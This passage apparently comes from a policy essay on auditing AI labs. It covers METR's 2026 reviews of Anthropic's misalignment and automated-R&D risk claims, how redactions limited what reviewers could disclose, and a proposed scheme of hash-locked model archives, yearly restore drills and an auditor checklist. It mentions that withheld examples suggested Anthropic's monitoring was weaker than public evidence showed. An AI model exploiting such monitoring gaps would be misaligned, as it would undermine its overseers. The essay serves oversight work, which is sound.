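METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an audit depends on the terms of access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

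Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review and did neither. But it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report, and those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore could not examine part of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

METR had much more access for a study published in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),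 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's access has continued to grow. Since October, six of its staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

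In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgement at all. She argues that safety standards cannot develop unless others can see the evidence, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She is right that an auditor's reputation is a poor substitute for evidence, but some evidence, such as model weights or instructions for building a weapon, should stay secret.

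As a compromise, the laboratory can lock everything the auditor saw, including the redacted parts, in the archive and publish a hash of it. A later reviewer with broader access rights can then confirm what the auditor relied on. Commercial secrets lose value over time, so the contract should set a date, perhaps two years later, to reconsider each redaction. It should also let the auditor disclose that redactions exist and whether they affected the conclusions.

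### A yearly restore drill

A laboratory shouldn't wait for an audit to find out whether its archive works. Once a year, it should restore one released model from the archive:

1. Someone outside the laboratory picks the model at random.
2. Staff who did not prepare the package retrieve it, using only the receipt and the written instructions.
3. Three key holders rebuild the key, and the staff decrypt the files and check every hash.
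4. The staff start the model, compare its token probabilities with the stored ones, and repeat twenty recorded tasks.
5. They lock a report of how long each step took and what went wrong.

The outsider should also change one bit in one of the retrieved files without telling the staff. If they don't notice, they are not checking the hashes properly.

Fast retrieval of the weights costs about $40, and renting 32 processors for a day costs about $1,500 at $2 an hour each, so staff time will probably be the largest expense. An internal audit team could run the drill and report to the board. The laboratory should repeat the drill after any major change, such as a move to a new storage company.

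The drill also helps with ageing hardware. While the old processors still work, the laboratory can run the model on both old and new ones, measure the difference, and lock the results together with a container image for the new type. An auditor in 2036 can then follow a series of small, measured changes and doesn't need to find a ten-year-old machine.

### Checklist for judging an archive

An auditor can answer most of these questions before retrieving any weights. A bad answer to either of the first two undermines almost everything else, while bad answers to the others usually just limit what the audit can conclude.

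| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Did an outsider have the hash before the audit began? | The laboratory supplies both the hash and the file |
| Do the stored versions match the receipts and the numbered runs? | Nobody can explain the gaps |
| Do the locks last beyond the audit? | Some end sooner, or use a mode that managers can override |
| Is there a second copy outside the laboratory's control? | Both copies are in accounts that the laboratory can close |
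| Can the key holders decrypt the files without the laboratory? | The laboratory holds three of the five shares |
| When did someone last restore a model? | Over a year ago, or only the team that built the package can do it |
| Do the archived outputs and scorer give the recorded score? | The laboratory kept only the score |
| Can the auditor compare the weights with what customers received? | Nobody kept answers or server logs from that time |
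| Who chose the samples? | The laboratory suggested them or knew them in advance |
| Can the auditor disclose what the laboratory withheld? | The contract forbids even mentioning redactions |
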